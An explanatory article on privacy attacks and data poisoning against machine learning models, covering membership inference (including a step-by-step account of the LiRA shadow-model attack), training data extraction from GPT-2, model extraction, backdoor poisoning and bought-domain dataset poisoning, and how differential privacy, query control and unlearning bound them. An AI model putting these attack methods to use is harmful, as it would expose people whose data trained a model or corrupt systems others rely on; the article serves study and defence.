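# Differential privacy, query control and machine unlearning as defences against privacy attacks and data poisoning

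## The attacks, and the defences NIST pairs with them

In machine learning, a developer supplies examples and an optimisation procedure derives the software's rules from them. The examples are called training data, each example is a record, and the resulting software is a model. A bank can use its past transactions to build a model that flags fraud, a hospital can build one that reads scans, and a technology company can build a language model from a large part of the public internet.

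A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so an attacker who can insert records into that data may be able to change what the model does. An attacker who can only use the finished model may still be able to learn what was in the training data or copy the model. Researchers call the study of both kinds of attack adversarial machine learning.

Three defences come up often in this field. Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure that limits how much any one record can change the result. Query control limits what users of a deployed model can ask and what they get back. Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular records from a model after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), pairs attacks with defences, including these three. The pairings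 are a good place to start, but judging them requires knowing how a model takes in its data and how the attacks extract it.

### How a model comes to memorise records

A classifier that sorts photographs by subject, for example, returns a probability for each possible label. During training, the developer runs labelled photographs through the model in small batches and computes a loss for each photograph, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

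The training program then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which each of the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) would have to move to lower the loss. It moves them all a small step that way and goes on to the next batch. In symbols, with w for the weights, η for the size of the step, B for the batch and d<sub>r</sub> for the direction that lowers the loss on record r:

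$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta \sum_{r \in B} d_r$$

The sum matters for privacy because every record in the batch contributes its own change to the weights. Ten thousand photographs of horses change the weights in roughly the same direction, so leaving one out makes very little difference. When a record is unlike the others, such as a mislabelled picture or the record of a patient with an odd combination of symptoms, training can lower its loss only by fitting that specific record, which is called memorisation.

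Large neural networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and co-workers in which networks memorised whole datasets with random labels, where there was no pattern to learn. Memorisation is also partly useful. Feldman proved that a model must memorise some training labels to get close to the lowest possible error on new data, and Brown and co-workers constructed two learning tasks that no model can do accurately without memorising. The intuition is that real data contain many rare kinds of case, and a single training record may hold all the available information about its kind. Any defence that suppresses memorisation is therefore likely to reduce accuracy somewhat, and the errors will tend to be on the rare cases.

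### What the attacker can see

An attacker with query access can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs, but cannot see its weights or training data. An image classifier may return only a label ("horse") or a label with a confidence ("horse, 97%"). A language model service may return only text, or text with the probability of each word. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack under these conditions black-box and consider it the most practical kind, because it needs only the interface built for ordinary users.

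An attacker who holds the weights, perhaps because the developer released them for download, is much better placed. They can compute the exact loss of any record, look at the gradients and modify the model. Nobody can count their queries, round off the answers or close their account, so query control does nothing against them. (In the strict terms of the taxonomy a white-box attacker knows the training data as well; someone with the weights but without the data is a grey-box attacker.)

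Cryptographic methods can keep the data hidden from everyone during training, but as Vassilev and colleagues point out, people who query the finished model may still extract information about the records from its answers.

### The attacks by name

*Membership inference* is deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, an insurer who establishes that a person's record was in the data learns that the person has been diagnosed with the disease. The idea began in genetics, where Homer and co-workers used it against published statistics about genomic data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, a 2024 paper on testing defences, treats membership inference as the most general form of leakage. It is also a component of stronger attacks.

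*Data reconstruction* recovers the content of training records from a model or from published statistics. For example, someone who combines enough tables of ages and household sizes for one city block may be able to work out each resident's age. Dinur and Nissim introduced the attack in a form that needed exponentially many queries, and later researchers reduced this to polynomially many. The US Census Bureau then did a large-scale study of the risk on its own data, and the results led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Against neural networks, the results depend heavily on what the attacker already has. Balle and co-workers could recover a training record from a model, assuming the attacker knew every other record. Haim and co-workers reconstructed training data from the weights of a classifier with two labels.

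For generative models, which output text or images, a more direct form of reconstruction is called *training data extraction*. For example, a user types the opening of someone's email signature, and the model completes it with that person's real telephone number. In an early attack on GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, researchers prompted the model with many different prefixes, then ran membership inference on the generated text to pick out the passages that came from the training set. Extraction works better the more the attacker knows at the outset, and larger models are more susceptible to it.

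*Property inference* is learning a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute, rather than about any single record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin machines, which can reveal whether the machines were patched against the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre.

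*Model extraction* is learning a model's parameters, architecture or abilities by querying it. For example, a competitor might send a paid service many inputs and train an imitation on the outputs. This threatens the owner's property, and a good copy also lets an attacker use white-box methods to plan other attacks.

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training records to change how the trained model behaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to teach its spam filter to let their later messages through. They could attempt this because the filter learned continuously from new mail. Models trained on web data are also vulnerable. Publishers often distribute large datasets as lists of links, and an attacker can buy some of the domains behind the links and replace the content.

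Availability poisoning makes the model worse on everything, while targeted poisoning changes its answer on a few chosen inputs. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first such attack, Gu and co-workers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, and the resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's class. Model poisoning alters the model's weights directly instead of the data. It is most common in federated learning, where many participants train on their own machines and send updates to a central server, because any dishonest participant can send a bad update.

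A *canary* is a defensive tool, an artificial record that a developer places in the training data to measure how much a model leaks. For example, the developer might add the sentence "the locker code is 58213" and, after training, test whether the model assigns a higher probability to 58213 than to other five-digit numbers. Because the developer invented the code, the model can only have learned it from that sentence.

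### A membership inference attack, step by step

Carlini and colleagues describe membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must say whether the record was in the training set.

The simplest strategy uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a record with a low loss is more likely to be one of them. The attacker computes a record's loss from the model's confidence in the correct label and answers "member" if the loss is below a chosen threshold. Yeom and co-workers proposed this attack, which needs one query and hardly any computation.

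Its weakness is that it uses one threshold for all records. A clear photograph of a horse gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, but a strange photograph may get a middling loss that would be very unlikely unless the model had trained on it. The attacker needs to know whether the loss is low for that particular record.

Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) makes this comparison using shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. The attacker proceeds as follows.

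1. Gather data similar to the target's training data, and train many shadow models on random samples of it, half of them with the record in question and half without.
2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence *p* in the record's correct label, and convert that to φ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The conversion stretches the scale near 0 and 1 and makes the values follow roughly a bell curve.
3. Compute the mean and variance of φ for the models that trained on the record, and separately for those that did not.
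4. Query the target model, compute its φ, and divide the likelihood of that value under the "with" curve by its likelihood under the "without" curve.

A high likelihood ratio suggests that the example was in the training data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test correctly identifies more training examples at a given false-positive rate than a threshold on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates this test, because it uses one number per model instead of all the weights and assumes that these numbers follow bell curves.

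An example with invented figures shows what the comparison adds. Suppose that models trained with a strange photograph give it an average φ of 4, models trained without it give it an average of −1, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives φ = 3.5, a confidence of about 97%, the ratio is roughly 22,000 to 1 in favour of membership. For a plain photograph of a horse, suppose the averages are 5.0 with and 4.8 without, the standard deviations are the same, and the target model gives 5.0, a confidence of 99.3%. The ratio is then 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership. But the horse photograph has the lower loss, so an attacker using a single loss threshold would classify it as a member before the strange photograph.

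LiRA's drawback is the computation needed to train its shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each model took about six minutes to train, so all 256 took about a day, and the same models were used for every record. They also tried a version that needs less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target's confidence is surprisingly high. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack with the same number of shadow models.

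*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes LiRA as widely regarded as the state of the art among black-box attacks at very low false-positive rates. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) also ranks it first, provided the attacker can train enough shadow models. An outsider can train many imitations of a small image classifier, but few could train even one of a leading language model.

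### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues argue that the obvious score for such an attack, its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, hides whether the attack exposes anyone with certainty. They compare two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Among 10,000 users, the first attack is right about those 10 users and about half of the other 9,990, for a total of about 5,005. The second also gets about 5,005 right, so both have an accuracy of 50.05%. Yet the first exposes ten people with certainty, while the second reveals almost nothing about anyone.

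A better score uses both the true-positive rate, which is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

The loss threshold does badly by this measure. Against a CIFAR-10 model that classified 92% of new images correctly, the attack was 60% accurate overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rates most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It was right every time on the 1% with the highest loss, so it is good at showing that a record was *not* in the training set.

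Carlini and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions, including the loss threshold and attacks by Shokri, Sablayrolles, Long and their respective co-workers. Shokri's early attack uses shadow models but does not adjust for the individual record. Sablayrolles's gives each record its own loss threshold, and Long's makes confident guesses only about outliers. CIFAR-100 is a harder photograph collection with a hundred classes.

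| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold (Yeom) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, no adjustment per record (Shokri) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| A threshold per record (Sablayrolles) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
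| Outliers only (Long) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack on outliers has the lowest accuracy in the table but the second-highest true-positive rate. Someone who chose an attack by its accuracy to test a defence would have used the loss threshold instead, and might have concluded that a leaking model was safe.

The difference is larger still when members are scarce, as they usually are in practice. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 were in the training data. An attack that is right 60% of the time on both members and non-members flags 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so only one in 67 flagged records is a member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, so it would flag about 8 members and 10 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, its true-positive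 rate was 2.2%, so it would flag about two members and, nine times out of ten, no non-members.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked a small version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, but with much less success, identifying 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A model's performance on new data is not a reliable guide to its safety either. Their CIFAR-10 models were far more accurate on new images than their models for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection (90% against 65%), yet were easier to attack at low false-positive rates. The 2026 study *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data closely tracks LiRA's success. Developers can use this ratio as a warning sign without running an attack, which would take more computation.

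### Which defences NIST matches to which attacks

Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive models, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones. For each attack, they describe the known mitigations and usually the faults of those mitigations. The table below collects what they write about the three defences in their sections on poisoning (2.3), privacy attacks against predictive models (2.4.5) and direct prompting attacks on generative models (3.3.3). A dash means that they don't pair that defence with that attack in these sections.

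| Attack | Differential privacy | Query control | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Protects by definition, with a bound on the attacker's success | – | Possible mitigation for leakage of a user's data |
| Data reconstruction | Protects by definition | – | Possible mitigation for leakage of a user's data |
| Property inference | Several negative results | – | – |
| Model extraction | No guarantee | Limit queries and detect suspicious ones; capable attackers can get round both | – |
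| Availability poisoning | – | – | – |
| Targeted poisoning | Proposed as a defence; may lower accuracy | – | – |
| Backdoor poisoning | – | – | – |
| Model poisoning | Helps to some extent, together with gradient clipping; usually lowers accuracy | – | – |
| Prompting attacks on generative models, including training data extraction | – | Usage restrictions and monitoring | Removal of harmful knowledge, to limit misuse; open to attack |

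The pairings rest on very different kinds of support. Differential privacy's protection against membership inference can be proved mathematically. A differentially private procedure gives nearly the same distribution of results whether or not a particular record is included, so an attacker who sees the result cannot tell with much confidence whether the record was used, whatever method they use. The strength of this protection depends on the privacy settings, and Vassilev and colleagues note that developers often choose weak ones to keep their models accurate. They recommend that developers also audit their models empirically, for instance with canaries.

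Differential privacy fails against some of the attacks in the table because it is designed to protect individual records. If 3,000 of the 10,000 records in a training set have a sensitive attribute, removing one of those 3,000 changes the share only from 30% to 29.99%. A procedure can therefore hide every individual record and still reveal the share. Differential privacy also does not hinder someone who wants to copy the model, since a model trained with it answers queries like any other.

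The support for query control is practical and weaker. Vassilev and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries and detecting suspicious ones to defend against model extraction, but they warn that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can circumvent such techniques and that developers should use them with caution. They list more measures for generative models. An owner can withhold settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, stop returning word probabilities, cap the total number of queries, log activity, and ban users who appear to be attacking. Vassilev and colleagues concede that such restrictions may also interfere with legitimate uses.

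For predictive models, the NIST taxonomy lists query limits only as a defence against copying the model, even though the membership inference attacks in the same chapter mostly rely on queries. For generative models, it lists restrictions on use as a defence against prompting attacks in general, including the extraction of training data. The taxonomy does not establish whether giving coarser answers protects the training records, which is an empirical question.

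Vassilev and colleagues use "unlearning" for two different purposes. As a privacy defence, it lets users have their data removed from a trained model, either by retraining or by adjusting the weights, which takes less computation. They say only that this could "potentially" reduce leakage. As a defence for generative models, it removes harmful knowledge or abilities, so that an attacker who gets past the other safeguards finds less to misuse. They add that attackers have already extracted supposedly unlearned data from such models. Their glossary combines the two purposes in a single definition, although success at one need not mean success at the other, since a model that no longer explains how to make a toxin may still reveal whose medical record it was trained on.

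The passages on poisoning do not mention unlearning, which is surprising because they show a clear need for it. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", a method of tracing an attack on a deployed model back to the malicious training records. Once a developer has found those records, the natural next step is to remove their effect on the model. Vassilev and colleagues instead list pruning (deleting parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning (further training on new data) as repairs for a backdoored model. Other researchers have proposed unlearning as a remedy for poisoning, but NIST has not endorsed the idea.

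Differential privacy by definition limits how much any single record, including a malicious one, can change the model, and Ma and co-workers proposed it as a defence against targeted poisoning attacks. But Jagielski and co-workers proved an impossibility result for defences against attacks on a whole subpopulation, such as all records that share certain features. Against model poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues describe differential privacy and gradient clipping (capping the size of each update) as incomplete protection. Most of the poisoning defences they list use other methods, such as filtering out suspicious records before training, or splitting the data among several models and combining their predictions by vote.

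### The status of the taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues state that the guidance is voluntary and leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. The guidance may still come to influence practice. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev, its lead author, said that the new index of attacks and mitigations would make it easier for companies to build products that check compliance.

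On 9 November 2026 NIST released an initial public draft of a later edition, again titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, all five of whom worked on the 2025 edition. The draft builds on the earlier series, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026. In the bulletin announcing it, NIST (2026) described its focus as attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence, and ways to mitigate them. Until NIST completes the draft, the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues remains the finished version. Since publishing that edition, NIST has corrected the authors' affiliations and noted an error in the index.

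### The influence of a single record

The taxonomy has separate chapters for privacy attacks, which extract information from a model, and poisoning attacks, which insert something into it. Both depend on a record's influence, meaning how different the model would be if that one record had been absent from the training data.

LiRA measures a record's influence on the model's confidence more or less directly, as the gap between the "with" curve and the "without" curve. Where the curves coincide, the attack can't tell whether the record was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues plotted the curves for individual CIFAR-10 images, using 1,024 models trained on random subsets, and found large differences from one image to the next. This agreed with earlier work by Feldman and Zhang, in which outliers had far more effect on a model than typical records did. A poisoner wants records with that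 much effect, and Koh and Liang designed poisoned records using influence functions, a statistical method for finding the training records that matter most to a given prediction. A canary is in effect a harmless poisoned record, which the developer makes strange on purpose so that the model will memorise it if it memorises anything.

Poisoning can also aid a privacy attack. An attacker who plants records may be able to raise the influence of someone else's records and so make the model leak. NIST's index lists backdoor poisoning among the privacy attacks on generative models.

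The influence of individual records also explains many of the pairings in the table. Differential privacy caps each record's influence in advance, so it helps against membership inference, reconstruction and small amounts of poison. The guarantee weakens as an attacker plants more records, because their small influences add up. Differential privacy does little against property inference or model extraction, which do not depend on any one record. Unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence afterwards, which is hard to do and to check when the record has affected every later step of training. Query control is meant to keep outsiders from detecting a record's influence without reducing it.

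## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy can apply to any computation that involves chance, whether it counts patients, publishes a table of averages or trains a neural network. Such a computation can give different results on the same data, and differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probabilities of those results.

### The definition

A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, in the form that Dwork and Roth give in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), if for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

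$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

This means that adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome, such as "the trained model is more than 90% confident about this patient's scan", to at most e<sup>ε</sup> times its original value, plus δ. Either dataset can take the role of D, so the same limit applies to a fall in the probability. If δ is 0 and the outcome has a probability of 20% without the record, its probability with the record is at most 22% at ε = 0.1 and 54% at ε = 1.

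The allowance δ must be very small. An algorithm that publishes each of 10,000 records in full with probability 1/10,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, yet it exposes one person per run on average. Dwork and Roth therefore call values of δ near 1/n, where n is the number of records, very dangerous.

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a model, so inspecting the model's weights cannot establish it, just as one draw cannot show whether a lottery was fair. The definition also requires any useful procedure to involve randomness. If a procedure without randomness gives different results on two datasets, then changing the first dataset into the second one record at a time must change the result at some step. An attacker who knows that the data is one of the two versions on either side of that step can tell which from the result, and so learns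 the record that differs.

Randomised response, a survey technique for embarrassing questions, is a simple example. Each student in a survey about cheating tosses a coin. On tails the student answers truthfully. On heads the student tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest student with probability 1/4. The ratio between the larger and smaller probability is 3 for either answer, so the procedure has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. The two datasets here differ in one student's true answer, not in whether the student took part. No single answer proves whether a student cheated, but the survey can still estimate the share who did. If 200 of 1,000 students have cheated, about 350 will answer "yes", and doubling that share and subtracting one half gives an estimate of about 20%.

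When a trusted organisation already holds the data, it can add the noise to the result instead. Suppose a hospital answers two questions exactly: how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and how many patients other than Mr X have it. The difference between the answers reveals whether Mr X has the trait, even though each question covers thousands of people. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the hospital can make a count ε-differentially private by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the typical error is about 10 patients, which is negligible in a count of 50,000 but too large for a count of 12 to be useful.

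### The limit on membership inference

For a given record, let S be the set of models for which a membership inference attack answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If the record was not there, the same probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

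$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

*That which we call private* (2019) states the bound in this form and credits it to earlier work by Hall and co-workers. The derivation does not depend on how the attack works, so the bound holds for LiRA with any number of shadow models and for attackers who know every other record in the training set.

With δ near 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate can be at most 0.27% at ε = 1. An attacker who accuses one non-member in a thousand will then find fewer than three members in a thousand. At ε = 8 the multiplier is 2,981, and the formula allows a true-positive rate of 298%, which is no limit. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second inequality:

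$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times (1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$$

This one does set a limit at ε = 8, but it is 99.97%. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which falls between these cases. Its true-positive rate is 84 times its false-positive rate, a higher ratio than any procedure with ε below about 4.4 would allow.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if every test between every pair of neighbouring datasets satisfies both inequalities.

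The inequalities also give the best possible accuracy when members and non-members are equally likely. Accuracy is highest where both kinds of error are equally common and both inequalities hold exactly, which puts each error rate at (1 − δ)/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>). With δ = 0 the best accuracy is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The limit on an attacker's accuracy is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that attackers can reach the limit in some cases but not in all. They can reach it with randomised response. The limit for ε = ln 3 is 75%, and an attacker who takes every student's answer as true will be right exactly 75% of the time.

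Attackers seldom start from even odds that a record was in the training data. According to *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, whatever they were at the start. If an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a customer's record was in a hospital's training data, the odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 1, they can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8, they can rise to about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. These figures assume δ = 0, and a positive δ allows rare results that shift the insurer's belief further.

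### The limit on reconstruction

An attacker who can reconstruct a training record can also tell that it was in the training data, so preventing membership inference prevents reconstruction. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes made this precise in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022). Their attacker knows the training algorithm, the finished weights and every training record except one. Suppose the missing record is one of two photographs. If the attacker can reconstruct it with an error smaller than half the distance between the two photographs, the reconstruction will be closer to the right one, and the attacker will know which photograph the developer used.

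Differential privacy also limits reconstruction directly. Let κ be the attacker's chance of success with the best guess they could make without seeing the model. For any candidate record, the attacker outputs that candidate at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as often when the model trained on it as when the model trained without it. Averaging over all the candidates, weighted by how likely each one is, gives the bound that Balle and colleagues proved for δ = 0:

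$$\Pr[\text{successful reconstruction}] \le \kappa \, e^{\varepsilon}$$

The factor e<sup>ε</sup> is the same as for membership inference, but it multiplies a different starting chance. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a training photograph of a car with a four-digit number plate. There are 10,000 possibilities, so κ is 1/10,000. At ε = 8 an attacker may be able to tell almost perfectly whether the photograph was in the training data, but their chance of reading the plate is at most 30%. For a random nine-digit number the limit at ε = 8 is three in a million. The table gives the limits at other values, again with δ = 0.

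| ε | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Best accuracy from even odds | Belief in membership, starting from 1% | Recovering a random four-digit number | Recovering a random nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% | 2.7% | 0.03% | 3 in a billion |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% | 36% | 0.55% | 55 in a billion |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% | 30% | 3 in a million |
| 12 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.9% | no limit | 16 in 100,000 |

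The limit disappears once ε reaches ln(1/κ), which is 9.2 for the number plate and 20.7 for the nine-digit number. This threshold can be far higher for a whole image. For an attacker who knows only the range in which a record's d numbers lie, Balle and colleagues proved that the chance of a close reconstruction is exponentially small in d if ε grows more slowly than d.

A larger ε requires less noise and so reduces accuracy less, which is useful when only the content of the data needs protection. On a social network, for example, membership is often public while the photographs are private. A developer who trains on the photographs could reasonably choose an ε that protects their content but doesn't hide who was in the data.

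The limited experimental evidence agrees with the theory. Balle and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct the missing training image from a classifier's weights. The network recovered recognisable images from ordinary classifiers but failed on those trained with differential privacy, even with a large ε. It failed partly because the attack was weak. Hayes and colleagues built a much stronger attack, which uses the noisy gradient from every training step. Without a list of candidate images, it began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

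The protection depends on what the attacker already knows. If a witness remembers the first two digits of the number plate, the attacker's baseline chance κ rises to 1/100, and the guarantee no longer limits the attacker's success once ε reaches 4.6. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a study of what the guarantees mean against realistic attackers, warns that a reconstruction bound may be uninformative without this baseline. When only two candidates remain, reconstruction is the same task as membership inference, and a large ε protects against neither.

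When an attacker has a shortlist of candidates, ε alone doesn't determine the risk. Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker ten candidate images, so a blind guess would succeed 10% of the time. They trained models with DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, under settings that all gave ε = 4 and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>. When each record had a 1% chance of entering each batch, they calculated that no attack could succeed more than about 20% of the time, and their own succeeded about 15% of the time. When the chance was 99%, the limit was about 35% and their attack reached 32%. They calculated these limits by analysing the noise in DP-SGD directly. The simpler bound κe<sup>ε</sup>, where κ is the success rate of a blind guess, gives no useful limit here because 0.1 × 54.6 is more than 1.

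These bounds limit the chance of a reconstruction falling within a chosen distance of the record. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, instead bound the average error of any reconstruction. This suits photographs, because even a blurred likeness can do harm. They calculate how many bits of information about one record DP-SGD can reveal, and compare that with how unpredictable such records are. On four image collections, including one of celebrities' faces, some error remained unavoidable even at ε above 10. The result is an average over the population of images, so it does not rule out a much better reconstruction of one face.

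### Using the model, reusing the data and protecting groups

Once a differentially private procedure has finished, nothing anyone does with the result can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the data. This property is called post-processing. To see why it holds, suppose someone asks a million questions of a model trained with differential privacy, and consider any set of answers they might receive. The definition limits how much one record can change the probability of training a model that would produce those answers, so the same limit applies to the probability of the answers.

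For a deployed model, this means that unlimited queries do not weaken the privacy guarantee. The same ε holds even if the developer returns full probabilities or publishes the weights, a property that query control lacks.

Post-processing also extends the guarantee to decisions that people base on the model. If an insurer would raise a customer's premium with probability 2% without the customer's record in the data, then at ε = 1 the probability with the record is at most about 5.4%. Dwork and Roth describe this as an economic promise that taking part cannot raise the probability of any harm by more than a known factor.

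Each further analysis of the original data weakens the privacy protection. If a student answers the cheating question 20 times, with new coin tosses each time, a cheat will give about 15 "yes" answers and an honest student about 5, so most of the protection is lost. Under the basic rule for combining analyses, called composition, the values of ε add up, and so do the values of δ. If a hospital trains two models separately on the same patients, each with ε = 1, their combined ε is 2.

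The basic rule is often too pessimistic, because the results of separate runs rarely all point the same way. For 100 analyses with ε = 0.1 each, it gives a total ε of 10. An earlier theorem reduces this to about 5.9 but adds 10<sup>−5</sup> to δ. Kairouz and colleagues built on that theorem to find the exact optimum. They constructed procedures that lose exactly that much privacy, so no general rule can do better. DP-SGD relies on composition, because each of its many training steps uses the data again.

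Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records at once. A guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records, because adding or removing them one at a time applies the factor e<sup>ε</sup> k times. In a medical survey with ε = 0.5, a family of four has a guarantee of ε = 2. The allowance δ grows much faster, to k·e<sup>(k−1)ε</sup>·δ. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, a group of ten has ε = 10 and δ of about 8%, which gives the group little protection.

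The tighter privacy bounds that better composition theorems provide do not carry over to groups. Dwork and Roth point out that the guarantee should weaken as the group grows. A survey would be useless if replacing every cancer patient in it with a healthy teenager did not change its results.

### What counts as one record

The definition protects "one record" but doesn't specify what counts as a record. Researchers call this choice the unit of privacy. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, explain that neighbouring datasets must differ in *all* the data about one unit, which may be a person or a secret. Developers usually treat each row or document as the unit because that is easy to program, but it may not match what people want protected.

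When differential privacy is applied per document, its guarantee is weaker for a secret that appears in many documents. Suppose that a company trains a language model on staff emails with ε = 0.5 per email, and that one email contains a five-digit locker code. An attacker's chance of recovering the code is at most 1.6 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a blind guess. If 20 emails contain the code, the guarantee for the group has ε = 10, and the limit rises to 22%. With 24 emails, the calculated bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker's chance.

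The company could make the secret itself the unit, but then it would have to find every email that contains the code, including those that spell it out in words. It would also have to do the same for secrets that nobody has told it about.

The same problem arises when one person has many records, but it is easier to handle because the developer often knows which records belong to whom. Dwork and Roth give the example of a system that recommends films. If the unit is a single rating, the system can hide whether someone watched a particular western, but not that they love westerns, because that shows in hundreds of ratings. At ε = 0.1 per rating, a viewer with 300 ratings has a guarantee of only ε = 30 for their whole history. If the unit is the viewer, the guarantee covers the whole history at the stated ε, however many films it contains. Protecting the whole history this way requires more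 noise, because a viewer can influence the result far more than one rating can.

In a social network, it is sometimes enough to protect single friendships rather than all of a person's connections. Dwork and Roth suggest that most of a person's contacts may be obvious from where they live and work, while one or two, such as a prospective employer, are sensitive.

### What the guarantee leaves out

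Suppose a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that knows Mr X smokes raises his premium. The study has harmed him, and the insurer now knows more about his health than before. Dwork and Roth hold that his privacy is still intact, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record. Differential privacy compares a world in which Mr X took part in the study with one in which he did not. His premium goes up in both, so differential privacy does not protect him from this harm, however small ε is.

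A differentially private model may still reveal a person's illness, if it has learned from others how that illness relates to public facts. A stricter definition, under which nobody could learn anything about Mr X, would forbid learning anything about people in general. Dwork and Roth illustrate this with an analyst who starts out believing that everyone has two left feet. The analyst will learn from any accurate survey that Mr X almost certainly has one left foot and one right foot.

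The guarantee does not cover property inference, for a similar reason. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define it as a game in which a developer trains a model on a sample from one of two populations and the attacker has to say which. For example, the attacker might try to tell whether a shop's fraud detector was trained on customers of whom 30% or 40% were in debt. Suri and Evans observe that such attacks are hard to distinguish from machine learning's purpose of learning about a population. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) also stresses that the attacker targets the population rather than the particular dataset drawn from it.

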